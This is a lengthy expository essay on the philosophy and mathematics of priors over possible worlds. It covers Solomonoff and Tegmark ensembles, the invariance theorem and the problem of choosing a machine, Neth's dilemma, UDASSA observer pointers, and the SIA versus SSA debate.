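Complexity weights work for computable structures because each has a finite description. Tegmark's full ensemble also contains structures built from arbitrary infinite strings of bits. There are uncountably many of these strings but only countably many finite descriptions, so almost all of these structures have no finite description. Their complexity K is infinite, so a prior with weights 2^-K assigns zero weight to nearly all of the full ensemble.

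Coin flips define a uniform measure on infinite bit strings. Each string has probability zero, while the set of strings that begin with a given n bits has probability 2^-n. Tegmark's *Parallel Universes* (2003) notes that weighting all infinite bit strings equally does not weight all mathematical structures equally. Applying the measure to structures would require choosing how to encode them as strings, and that choice would determine their weights.

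A prior can be impossible to approximate even when every universe it covers has a finite description. Every universe in Schmidhuber's wider set has one, so a complexity prior exists there. But no program, even one allowed to revise its answers forever, can approximate the broadest such prior, because it would have to determine which other programs' outputs eventually stop changing. Schmidhuber suggests discarding this prior, on the view that a measure nobody can describe doesn't exist.

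He also includes a proof by Hutter that this class has no universal prior. Such a prior would have to give every string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any other approximable prior gives it. For any candidate P, the proof divides the strings into blocks, with at least 2n strings in the nth block. In each block, it gives the string with the lowest weight n times its weight under P, and gives the other strings zero. The new weights still add up to at most one, but on the chosen strings they exceed P by a factor of n, so no fixed fraction works for every block. The full proof also accounts for programs having only estimates of P. Universal priors do exist for some narrower classes, including one that goes beyond ordinary computability.

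Tegmark's restriction to computable structures avoids these difficulties, but it conflicts with almost every successful theory in physics, because those theories use real or complex numbers. He considers replacing the real numbers with algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Programs can compare algebraic numbers exactly, but the integral of an algebraic function is not always algebraic, and physicists need integration to solve their equations. He guesses that if the restriction is right, the structures it excludes were never well defined.

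### Replies from the ensemble theorists

Critics have long complained that an ensemble of everything fits any observation. *Refuting the Metaphysics of Wolfram and Tegmark* (2024) calls a model that runs all rules flexible but vacuous, because some further rule must determine which rules apply when. Tegmark answers that his ensemble doesn't contain everything people can imagine. Mathematicians work hard to prove that structures exist, and many imaginable things have no exact definition. This restriction excludes an omnipotent being who can enter every other structure, but it doesn't exclude misleading evidence, because any finite record of data is a finite table, which is a mathematical structure.

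Hutter replies by deriving the weights from the ensemble itself. He assumes that the run-everything universe is real and that we are equally likely to be in the output of any program up to L symbols long, then lets L grow. If the shortest program that fits our observations has length l, adding unread symbols to its end gives about 2^(L−l) longer programs that do the same thing. A theory with l = 100 therefore has about a thousand times as many copies as one with l = 110, whatever L is, so Occam's razor follows without an explicit preference for short programs.

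The derivation is sound, but it counts programs, and two programs that differ only in unread symbols produce the same universe. Counting each universe once removes the advantage and brings back the problem of assigning equal weights over an infinite set. Hutter acknowledges that the resulting distribution over universes is far from uniform. He also shows that the ensemble hardly changes the search for a theory. Finding our universe in the output of running every program requires specifying q, the program that generates our universe, so describing the ensemble together with q takes only a constant number of bits more than describing q alone.

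Schmidhuber's prediction that simple universes are more likely also has an exception, which he points out himself. One short program copies its random input to the output forever. The histories it prints have a positive total probability under the prior, even though each one has probability zero. An observer could therefore be in a maximally complex universe, and the prior doesn't guarantee that apparent noise has a short hidden cause. Schmidhuber's preferred alternative, the Speed Prior, penalises long computations and does predict that apparent noise has such a cause.

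The philosopher John Leslie raised a related worry about induction. If every universe exists, many match ours until today and then go wild, and there seem to be far more ways to go wild than to stay orderly. Standish, in *Why Occam's Razor*, answers with the uniform measure on infinite bit strings. An observer reads only finitely many bits before attaching a meaning to a string, and the probability of a meaning s is

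$$P_O(s)=\sum_{p\,:\,O(p)=s}2^{-|p|}$$

where O is the observer's way of interpreting strings and |p| is the number of bits it reads. Air molecules that come together as a fire-breathing dragon would require the states of some 10^30 molecules to be specified, so the probability is negligible.

The answer depends on O. Under the same uniform measure, an observer that read a first bit of 1 as "dragon" and needed thirty more bits to recognise empty air would see dragons half the time. Standish requires O to tolerate errors in its input, as human pattern recognition does. That requirement doesn't exclude this observer, because it ignores every bit after the first and so tolerates errors in them. Tegmark calls the same weakness in his 2^-n measure a major concern, because the weights depend on how structures are encoded as bits and he knows of no obvious choice of encoding.

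## How the choice of description language changes the weights

Tegmark's worry about encodings applies to every prior that weights worlds by description length, because those lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. A theorem limits how much the lengths can differ between machines, and defenders of the Solomonoff prior rely heavily on it.

### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can run every program, it can run an interpreter for V. This is a string v such that U, when it reads v followed by any program p, does whatever V does with p. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives a short proof of the theorem. Take the shortest program for x on V and put v in front of it. The result is a program for x on U, so

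$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+\ell(v)$$

where ℓ(v) is the length of v. The same argument works in the other direction, with an interpreter for U that runs on V. If c is the length of the longer interpreter, the complexities of x on the two machines differ by at most c. The constant depends on the machines but not on x.

The weight 2^-K can therefore differ between the machines by a factor of up to 2^c. If both interpreters are 300 bits long, which is about 38 characters of ordinary text, this limit is about 2 × 10^90. The odds between two worlds can change even more, because a change of machine can lengthen one description and shorten the other. For example, the theorem allows world A to take 1,000 bits on V and 1,300 on U, while world B takes 1,200 on V and only 900 on U. The odds would then favour A by 2^200 on V and B by 2^400 on U.

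### A machine that makes one world almost free

Müller shows how bad the dependence on the choice of machine can get. A string s of a million coin flips almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary universal machine. But we can define a new machine that reads the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, the machine prints s and stops. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would.

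The new machine is still universal, because every old program runs on it with a 1 in front. But the shortest program for s is now one bit long instead of about a million, and the weight of s is more than 1/2. If s is the history of a world, that world outweighs all the others put together. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant c too large to be useful. The new machine needs only one extra bit to simulate the ordinary one, but an interpreter that lets the ordinary machine simulate the new one has to contain s, so c is about a million.

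Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call such cases "more of a philosophical nuisance" and compare them to wiring a long arbitrary number into a computer's hardware. Such a machine is obviously contrived, but the theory treats all universal machines alike and does not define "contrived".

### Why prediction survives the change and worlds do not

In sequence prediction, the constant matters less as data accumulate. If U can interpret V with 300 bits, the bound on a mixture's total penalty implies that a predictor using U incurs a total penalty at most 300 bits larger than one using V, however long the data. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes a similar point about the number of wrong predictions. When the data follow a computable pattern, the pattern's complexity limits that number, so changing the machine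 changes the limit only by a constant.

In the short run, the choice of language can still change predictions. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a reasoner that has seen ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the switching program is shorter, and a predictor that uses this machine may predict a one next. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. More zeros would correct this particular mistake.

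Bayes' rule changes the odds between two worlds only when they assign different probabilities to the evidence. So if two worlds give the reasoner the same evidence, their odds stay permanently at the values set by the choice of description language.

Suppose that one world contains only our universe, and that another contains our universe and a second one from which no signal ever reaches us. Describing the second universe probably takes extra bits on an ordinary machine, but on a machine with the right built-in command, the pair has a shorter description than our universe alone. A reasoner that only wants to predict its camera does not need to decide between the two worlds. But suppose that in the larger world, pressing a certain button hurts someone in the second universe. If a reasoner cares about this, its decision whether to press the button may depend entirely on the choice of machine.

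Sterkenburg warns that "up to a constant" can mislead, because what it guarantees depends on the order of the choices. If someone fixes two machines and then lets a sequence grow, its complexity per bit is the same on both in the limit. If someone fixes the sequence and then picks the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount. The first case covers a growing data stream, but a world falls under the second because it is a fixed object whose description doesn't get longer as the reasoner observes it.

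### Beliefs that an agent never tests

A bad choice of machine can also do permanent harm, even when an experiment would settle the question. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, has a Solomonoff-style prior over environments that respond to its actions, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for almost any rule of behaviour, there is a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it.

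Leike and Hutter start from any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments for as long as the agent follows that policy. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever. They mix this environment with the ordinary mixture in the ratio 1 to ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent starts out about 99% sure that it is in the environment that punishes deviation. While it follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same data, so it remains 99% sure. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, deviating has an expected value below 0.01, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

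In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogmatic prior is built around a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior scores 1/3, while random guessing would score 1/2. The agent predicts its own future accurately, but it is wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, and it never finds out because it never tries. Leike and Hutter conclude that there is no invariance theorem for AIXI.

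Extra exploration helps here. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts for a while on one hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs. The agent would eventually break the rule and discover that no punishment follows. But Leike and Hutter note that a thorough explorer must take actions it expects to be disastrous. Exploration also can't help with the button, because pressing it changes nothing the reasoner will ever observe.

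### The search for a natural machine

A privileged machine would settle which description language to use. Müller looks for one, starting with the ordinary and contrived machines. The contrived machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate the contrived one. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general.

To assign a weight to each universal machine, Müller defines a random walk over all of them. After a machine reads one bit, its response to the remaining input defines a new machine. At least one of the two possible bits leads to another universal machine. If both do, a coin flip decides which bit to use. If the walk settled into a steady pattern, each machine's weight would be the share of time the walk spends at that machine. A weighted average over the machines would then give every string a probability that favours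 no particular machine.

The walk doesn't settle. Müller constructs a chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …, in which M_i reads i bits. If all the bits are zeros, the walk goes to some ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it goes to M_{i+1}. The chance of staying on the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third and so on. The product of these chances is about 0.29, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least that chance of never returning to it. Every machine's long-run share is therefore zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

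Some smaller sets of machines do have a steady pattern. In Müller's example, every machine in the set has a reset code that sends it back to one chosen universal machine. But the resulting weights depend on the code and the chosen machine. There is also a more general obstacle. If a set has a steady pattern, relabelling the outputs of all its machines by a computable one-to-one rule gives another set that has one, with each string's probability transferred to its new label. If a set already contains all its relabelled versions, infinitely many strings must have equal probability, so each must have probability zero, which is the same problem as with equal weights on infinitely many universes.

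Müller interprets relabelling as a choice of how to describe physical things. A file on the state of a box of gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and there is no physical reason to choose one format over the other. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail, which goes beyond the theorems, since they are about random walks of this kind. But it is hard to see how a rule could pick out one machine without ranking some labels for worlds above others.

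Rathmanner and Hutter suggest counting a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine, and they propose a processor's assembly language as a fairly unbiased candidate. A programming language can make a long arbitrary string look simple by giving it a one-letter name, but the compiled program still has to contain the string. They admit that nobody has agreed on a reference machine and that looking for the most natural one is circular.

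Requiring short interpreters also fails to exclude some bad machines. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine with the dogmatic prior needs −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run ordinary programs, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary machine has to specify the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. This interpreter should also be short if the policy is "do nothing".

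The test does preserve large differences in complexity. If every machine in a group can interpret every other using at most 300 bits, switching between them changes the difference in complexity between two worlds by at most 600 bits. By Hutter's rough figures, the loop that prints the binary numbers would therefore stay simpler than a simulation of known physics on every machine in the group, which is an unwanted result.

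### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff priors usually respond to the lack of a natural machine by appealing to convergence. Any two Solomonoff priors, once normalised to obey the rules of probability, give zero probability to the same sets of data sequences. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to future data shrinks to zero as evidence comes in. This happens with probability one under either prior, though not on every possible sequence.

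Critics also object that no computer can calculate a Solomonoff prior, and the usual answer is that computers can approximate one. Neth argues that this answer conflicts with the usual answer to the objection about language choice. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. The proof builds the sequence one bit at a time by computing which bit is more likely under the prior and writing down the other. Each bit then has probability at most 1/2 given the earlier bits, so the whole infinite sequence has probability zero.

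Two computable priors can therefore rule out different sequences, and the convergence theorem no longer applies to them. The coin-flip prior gives probability zero to an endless run of zeros, while another computable prior might give it probability 1. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero probability 1/2, and the second gives it probability 1. Neth cites a later theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart: if one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two diverging as far as possible on shared evidence. One could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would assume something about the world beyond computability, and the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid such assumptions.

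So a defender can have convergence or a usable prior, but not a guarantee of both. Neth considers the objection that the approximations are only tools for reporting the reasoner's real, uncomputable prior, and replies that a physical reasoner probably can't have such a prior. The argument leaves open whether sensible approximations would diverge in practice.

The dilemma hardly arises for a prior over worlds, because the Blackwell–Dubins convergence theorem covers only events in the data stream. The existence of a second, unobservable universe is not such an event, so two ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power could disagree about it forever.

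### Whether the theory supports Occam's razor

The choice between equivalent worlds would have a principle behind it if the Solomonoff approach showed that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg doubts that it shows this, partly because the same class of priors can be defined in several mathematically equivalent ways. One definition feeds fair coin flips to a universal machine, which makes the weights appear to favor short programs. Others use a different computable source of randomness, or start from a list of hypotheses with any computable positive weights. These definitions give the same class of priors without the direct link to program length.

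Sterkenburg also points out that every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which probable things have short descriptions. "Simple" is relative to a code just as "probable" is relative to a distribution. Until someone gives an independent reason for choosing the code, saying that a prior favours simple worlds means little more than that it favours the worlds to which it assigns high probability. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a "most natural" machine look suspiciously like arguments for particular assumptions about the world.

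This criticism is more serious for a prior over worlds than for a predictor, which can be reliable without Occam's razor. When worlds produce the same evidence, their relative weights depend entirely on the razor.

### The language of physics, or no privileged language

Choosing the machine by looking at physics uses evidence to choose a prior that is supposed to come before the evidence. It also fails to separate equivalent worlds. The known laws are short in physicists' mathematical language, which seems a good reason to prefer machines on which they stay short, but physicists have more than one such language. Many-worlds quantum mechanics and Bohmian mechanics, for example, are usually taken to agree on all the experiments anyone can do. The Bohmian world has a shorter description in a language whose basic terms include particle paths than in one with wave functions alone, so choosing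 between the languages is much the same as choosing between the worlds.

The other option is to accept that the prior is subjective. Neth observes that the dilemma doesn't threaten Bayesians who already accept this, and quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who was not distressed that honest people who share all their information might still disagree. Leike and Hutter similarly regard AIXI as a theory relative to a choice of machine. This position is consistent and probably the most defensible, but it means that a prior over objective worlds can itself be subjective. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism leaves the prior unspecified, so its users face the same choice. A theory that adds a pointer to an observer also requires a choice of machine to determine the pointer's description length.

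## What it costs to point to an observer

A world hypothesis can predict observations once it comes with a pointer, the extra information that picks out one observer in the world. A world together with a pointer is a centred hypothesis. The pointer can be a program p that reads the history of the world w and prints one observer's data.

Free pointers would achieve little, because some pointer into the string of all binary numbers prints any data whatever. The usual remedy is to charge for both parts:

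$$\text{weight}(w,p)\approx 2^{-(K(w)+K(p\mid w))}$$

Here K(p | w) is the length of the shortest program for the pointer on a machine that can also read the shortest program for w. Suppose a world takes 1,000 bits and the pointer takes another 50. A rival world takes 1,020 bits, but pointing to an observer with the same data takes only 10. The rival's total is 20 bits shorter, so it gets about a million times the weight.

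### From Dai's mailing list to UDASSA

The idea goes back to the programmer Wei Dai and a mailing list about theories on which every possible universe exists. In *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) listed four candidate probability measures over "observer-instants". One gives every observer-instant the full weight of its world. Dai rejected it at once, because simple counting programs whose output contains enormous numbers of observers would dominate. Another divides each world's weight equally among its observer-instants. This works only if their number is finite, and it depends heavily on who counts as an observer.

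The other two candidates avoid counting observers. The simpler one encodes each observer-instant as a string of bits and gives it that string's weight under the Solomonoff prior. The last works with the programs' inputs instead and gives the same probabilities for what you observe now.

The programmer Hal Finney named the string version UDASSA, after the "universal distribution" (also called the Solomonoff prior) and the "absolute self-selection assumption". Finney's undated *Summary of UDASSA* defines an observer-moment as a stretch of consciousness too short to contain any perceptible change. The assumption is that you should regard your present moment as a random draw from all such moments, with probabilities given by the universal distribution.

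Worlds and pointers are not part of this definition, but enter through a conjecture about which programs are short. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) "strongly" suspects that most of an observer's weight comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer from it. A program that contained the observer's whole state as a table would be much longer.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented the theory in 2011, according to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano (2011) notes that people typically use a complexity prior to choose a universe and then a different rule to count the observers in it. He proposes applying the complexity prior directly to experiences. Dai (2019) recalls in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* having abandoned the approach by 2011.

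### Hutter's price for a location

Hutter reaches a similar formula from physics. To avoid arguments about human minds, he takes the observer to be a video camera. A program q generates the universe, and a second program s reads that universe and outputs the camera's recording. Among the pairs that reproduce the recording so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length, Length(q) + Length(s). UDASSA instead adds up the weights of all programs that print the observer's data. Hutter also assumes an objective world exists, an assumption UDASSA does not need.

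He uses lists to estimate how many bits it takes to specify a location. If about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, 75 bits pick out the Sun from a list ordered by date of formation. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one person among seven billion. The total is 111 bits, far fewer than the 16,000 he guesses the laws of physics require.

On this account, astronomers were right to accept ever larger worlds. Moving the Sun to the centre made the observer harder to locate and added a change of coordinates to s, because astronomers' tables record the sky as seen from Earth. If both models had fitted the tables equally well, the Sun-centred one would have been better only if it shortened q by more than it lengthened s. In fact, the Earth-centred model also made more errors, and Hutter counts the bits needed to correct errors as part of a theory's length.

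The figure of 111 bits leaves out a good deal, because a program that sorts stars or people must first recognise them in a list of field values. Hutter mentions coordinates as an alternative. The visible universe has room for about 4 × 10^83 brain-sized volumes, and its history contains about 4 × 10^18 tenths of a second, so roughly 340 bits can specify one brain-sized region at one moment. But the pointer must still turn the fields in that region into data, and Kosoy and Appel expect this translation to make a hypothesis considerably longer.

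Modern cryptography allows a computer to run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. Rice discusses a case in which a computer runs an encrypted simulation of your brain and the only key is in another galaxy. A pointer to your experience then has to locate the key as well as the computer. If each takes 340 bits to find, the need for a key divides the weight by a further 2^340.

### Programs that contain everything

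Including the pointer's length in the length of a hypothesis blocks the inference that we are probably the product of a trivial counting program because, as Finney (1999) notes in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, such a program eventually produces the pattern of any mind. It also removes the advantage of the program that runs every program, because a pointer into that program's output must contain both q and s. If the program takes 300 bits and the instructions for searching its output take 200, the run-everything hypothesis has a weight 2^500 times smaller than the ordinary hypothesis it contains.

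Hutter assumes that locating our universe in the string of all binary numbers takes as many bits as a complete record of the universe. Adding these bits turns the counting hypothesis from the shortest theory into the longest. However, a pointer is a program, so it could simulate our physics, produce the record and calculate where that record occurs in the string. The counting hypothesis would then be only a fixed number of bits longer than ordinary physics. It would still have no advantage, and it would make the same predictions because its pointer contains the same physics.

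The trick also works with an empty world, if the pointer simulates the physics and then outputs the camera's data. The total length is about the same as before, and no evidence can distinguish the two hypotheses. Hutter suggests that a non-trivial world program q in the best pair might count as evidence for an objective reality. But whether the physics belongs in q or in the pointer s may depend on a few bits of overhead, and therefore on the choice of universal machine.

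A commenter on Christiano's post makes a related objection. A world plus a pointer determines the observer's subjective state, so the state alone, with a pointer that merely copies it, is at most a constant more complex than the world and its pointer. The commenter concludes that solipsism should get massive weight. Christiano accepts that the approach is solipsistic in this sense and replies that other people's mental states are probably just as easy to describe.

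That reply is adequate for a prior over experiences, but a prior over objective worlds needs more, such as a rule that pointers may locate and translate but not simulate. Neither Hutter nor the UDASSA posts supply such a rule, and translation would be hard to distinguish from simulation, since translating field values into camera data is itself a long computation.

### A limit on the weight of a crowded world

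For any one world, the shortest programs for its pointers form a prefix-free set. Kraft's inequality then limits their combined weight:

$$\sum_p 2^{-(K(w)+K(p\mid w))}=2^{-K(w)}\sum_p 2^{-K(p\mid w)}\le 2^{-K(w)}$$

No number of observers can therefore raise a world above the weight that its own description gives it.

For example, suppose identical observers occupy a row of numbered rooms, and a pointer needs only the room number. One prefix-free code writes the number in binary, with one 0 in front for each digit after the first. Room 1 is coded as 1, room 2 as 010, room 3 as 011 and room 4 as 00100. Room 1 gets a weight of 1/2, rooms 2 and 3 get 1/8 each, and rooms 4 to 7 get 1/32 each. These groups have total weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the weights in an infinite row add up to one. The first million rooms have all but about a millionth of this total, so making the row infinite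 adds almost nothing.

The limit matters less in a world where pointing to an observer takes many bits. Suppose one world has a single copy of you with a 300-bit pointer, and an equally simple world has 2^40 copies (about a trillion), each with a 300-bit pointer. The second world gets about a trillion times as much weight from its pointers, but their total is 2^-260, far below the limit of one.

Copying an observer can also leave the total weight unchanged. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* describes someone copying the only instance of you in a universe. Specifying which copy you are then takes one more bit, so each copy has half the original weight. By this reasoning, a universe with a trillion times as many copies of you is only a few times as likely. Christiano, by contrast, writes that running two simulations of a brain instead of one generally doubles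 the probability of its experiences.

The formula allows both results. If the shortest pointers are coordinates, those of two separate brains may be equally long, in which case the total doubles. If the shortest pointer specifies the original and its path through the copying, it needs an extra bit to pick out one copy. Whether worlds with more observers should get more weight is a separate dispute.

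### Does the shortest program contain a world?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a long critique of UDASSA in 2021. One of his doubts concerns Finney's conjecture that the shortest program for your data simulates a world and extracts your observations from it, and that the program's text has a separate section for each task.

The usual argument for the first assumption compares the two-part program with a plain transcript of the data. Carlsmith accepts that the transcript is probably longer, but these are only two of the computable ways to produce the data. A commenter on Christiano's post raises similar doubts, suggesting running an ordinary compression algorithm on a description of the mental state. The commenter also asks whether all of quantum mechanics is really implicit in the mind of Socrates.

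Christiano says that a universe plus a pointer is the most concise description if the observer has seen enough of the universe. A camera that has recorded physics experiments for years probably meets this condition. One moment of Socrates' consciousness may not, since a much cruder world could produce it. This matters because UDASSA assigns weights to single moments.

The same commenter worries that in quantum theories where every outcome happens in some branch of the world, a pointer that lists the result of every random event since the big bang could be longer than a transcript of the brain. But events that leave no trace in the observer's data do not reduce the total weight of the pointers to that data. If two branches differ only in a distant coin flip, each has a pointer that is one bit longer, and their weights add up to the weight of a single pointer without that bit. A flip that the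 observer remembers does halve the total weight, as it would under any theory that treats the coin as fair.

Carlsmith finds the second assumption less plausible. A program might save bits by specifying the world and the observer together. He imagines a pointer that reuses the program for the world as an address. An observer at that address would have a very short pointer and a correspondingly large weight.

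A standard theorem, the chain rule for K, answers part of this. The shortest program for a world and pointer together has length K(w) + K(p | w), up to a constant, so describing any given pair in two separate parts adds little length. The formula already covers Carlsmith's address trick, because the pointer can read the program for w. The theorem doesn't show that the shortest program for the data specifies a recognisable world. It does confirm that the person at the lucky address gets the extra weight.

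### Observers in simple places

In the row of rooms, the person in room 1 has four times the weight of the person in room 2, although they are in the same world, have identical experiences, and differ only in the length of the number that specifies their room. Carlsmith regards this as a large and unsupported metaphysical claim.

He tests the claim with bets. Suppose that only rooms 1 and 2 are occupied. Under UDASSA with this code, each person should be 80% confident of being in room 1. Each should then accept a bet that pays $1 in room 1 and costs $2 in room 2, because its expected gain is 40 cents. But together the two people lose $1 every time.

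Real pointers would probably not use door numbers, but any other method of locating observers would also favour some over others. Rice imagines finding a place by repeatedly halving the universe, starting from some natural origin. A person whose place takes k fewer bits to specify than another's has 2^k times the weight, and anyone's weight can change as they move around. A commenter asks Christiano whether living near a supermassive black hole would increase a person's weight. It would if describing the black hole and then the route from it to the person took fewer bits than giving the person's position directly.

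Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, points out that you can't be equally likely to be each of infinitely many observers, for the same reason that infinitely many universes can't have equal weights. Carlsmith considers the ability to handle infinite worlds UDASSA's main attraction. But Dai's argument does not require unequal weights for two people in two rooms. One could use equal weights whenever the number of observers is finite, but then the odds of being in room 1 rather than room 2 would depend on whether the row of rooms ever ends, which also seems arbitrary.

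In another reply, which Finney quotes in a message from the 1999 thread on consciousness, Dai compares the observer to a card player who has just received a hand. The player knows the cards, so the odds of the deal no longer matter for playing the hand, though they help explain why the player has it. Similarly, Dai argues, the weights explain why you are this observer, but you should not use them to draw new conclusions. This reply works for people who know where they are, but not for the people in the two rooms, who have to decide about the bet without having seen their door numbers.

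One can also treat the weights as measures of how much to care. Christiano uses them as an input to his preferences over possible experiences, so he makes no claim about where a person is likely to wake up. Carlsmith replies that the suffering of the person in room 2 is just as real, and that caring four times as much about the person in room 1 looks like a prejudice about numbers.

### Nobody knows the shortest pointers

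Carlsmith's most practical objection is that UDASSA gives hardly any usable answers. He describes a coin toss that creates ten identical people in a row of rooms if it lands heads and 90 if it lands tails. Prime numbers label the rooms, the people's hats get larger along the row, and pigeons on some of the hats sing songs of varying popularity. Two common rules for counting observers immediately give a probability of heads, 1/10 under one and 1/2 under the other. UDASSA's answer depends on whether the shortest pointers use the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of.

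Other theories of ideal reasoning also require calculations that people can't do, but a rough Bayesian estimate has the same structure as the exact calculation and usually comes close to it. Carlsmith sees no comparable approximation here, because one unknown pointer may outweigh all the others, and people's guesses about it tend to reproduce the answer they already favoured.

The choice of universal machine makes this worse. The 1999 post *Computability of consciousness* describes a "measuring engine" built so that a couch has a simple translation into Einstein's brain. On such a machine, a pointer to Einstein's experiences can pick out the couch.

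Defenders of UDASSA can cite a bound on its likelihood ratio against any other sampling rule, which, according to LessWrong's tag page *UDASSA*, depends only on that rule's complexity. A computable rule such as "pick a random human" is itself a way of pointing to an observer, so the universal distribution already includes it. If the rule takes 200 bits to write, UDASSA gives every observation at least 2^-200 times the probability that the rule gives it.

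This bound limits the total error over a long series of predictions, as it does for the ordinary Solomonoff prior, but a factor of 2^200 allows almost any answer to a single question, such as the coin toss with the hats. Carlsmith adds that anyone can spread their confidence over several sampling rules without adopting UDASSA.

### Why you are not a quark

In the language of physics, a pointer to one quark might need only an index and a few instructions. A pointer to a person's visual experience is longer because it has to specify a shifting collection of atoms and how to interpret their activity. Carlsmith asks why, if short pointers get most of the weight, we find ourselves to be people rather than quarks.

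Finney raises a similar question about being a table or the number 3. He sees no contradiction in "being" an unconscious object, since people are unconscious every night, but he recommends comparing only objects whose nature and complexity resemble our own. This restriction gives the expected answer, but it again requires deciding who counts as an observer, which Dai's string measure was supposed to make less important. Rice considers leaving simple objects in the distribution and using a utility function that ignores them. That helps with decisions but doesn't explain why we find ourselves among the complicated objects.

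Bayes' rule removes part of the puzzle. A hypothesis that points to a quark outputs the quark's data, so your own data rule it out, however short the pointer is. The prior weight of these quark hypotheses doesn't affect the odds between the hypotheses that remain. Carlsmith also concedes that rival theories of self-location take it for granted that we are observers.

Carlsmith's remaining objection is to how a defender may respond to the surprise, by reasoning that since we are observers, pointers to observers must be shorter than they seemed. He objects that this adjusts the theory after its prediction has failed. The guarantee about rival rules still limits how much worse UDASSA can predict our data than a rule restricted to observers. If a definition of "observer" takes 10,000 bits, UDASSA gives our data at least 2^-10,000 times the probability that such a rule would. The number of bits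 the definition takes is unknown, and it depends on what has to happen in a physical system for an observer to be there.

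## Whether worlds with more observers deserve more weight

UDASSA reduces each observer's weight according to the length of the pointer needed to locate that observer. A more common approach gives each world a prior weight and then corrects it for the number of observers in that world. Most of the debate concerns two correction rules. The weights they give can differ by enormous factors even when every world has finitely many observers, and infinite populations cause further problems.

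### SIA and SSA

Let P(w) be the prior weight of a world w, and let n(w) be the number of observers in it who have exactly your evidence e. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the two:

$$P_{\text{SIA}}(w\mid e)\propto P(w)\,n(w)$$

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000) proposed the self-sampling assumption (SSA) in *Observational selection effects and probability*. It treats you as a random member of a "reference class", the set of observers you could have turned out to be. If r(w) members of this class live in w, then

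$$P_{\text{SSA}}(w\mid e)\propto P(w)\,\frac{n(w)}{r(w)}$$

So the number of observers like you matters under SIA, and their share of the reference class matters under SSA.

*Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of Bostrom's 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, gives an example in which a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one observer with a black beard and one with a white beard, in separate rooms. If it lands tails, the machine creates only the black-bearded one. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then sees their beard in a mirror.

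SSA and SIA each depart from the coin's own odds at one of the two stages. In the dark, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2, because all observers have the same evidence however the coin landed. SIA gives heads 2/3, because heads produces two observers with that evidence and tails only one. If you then see a black beard, SIA returns to 1/2, because exactly one observer sees this in either case. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the probability of heads falls to 1/3, because the observer who sees the black beard is one of two in the class if the coin landed heads and the only one if it landed tails.

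### Two worlds compared

Suppose world A has a 400-bit description and contains 10^10 observers, while world B has a 410-bit description and contains 10^20 observers. Every observer in both worlds has the same evidence as you.

| Rule | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity alone | 1 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| SIA | 10^10 | 10^20 | about 10 million to 1 for B |
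| SSA | 1 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| Pointers, equal length within each world | 1 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| Full non-indexical conditioning | 1 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 for A |

B's ten extra bits divide its weight relative to A by 2^10, or 1,024. Under SIA, its larger population multiplies that relative weight by 10 billion, so B ends up with about 10 million times the weight of A. Each doubling of B's population offsets one extra bit of description, so B would have more weight than A until its description was more than 33 bits longer.

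For the pointer rule, the table's figures are based on codes that all have the same length within a world and are as short as that allows, about 33 bits in A and 66 in B. The weights of all the pointers in a world then add up to about one. If pointing to an observer took 100 bits in both worlds, the pointers' total weight in B would be 10 billion times that in A, and the odds would match SIA's.

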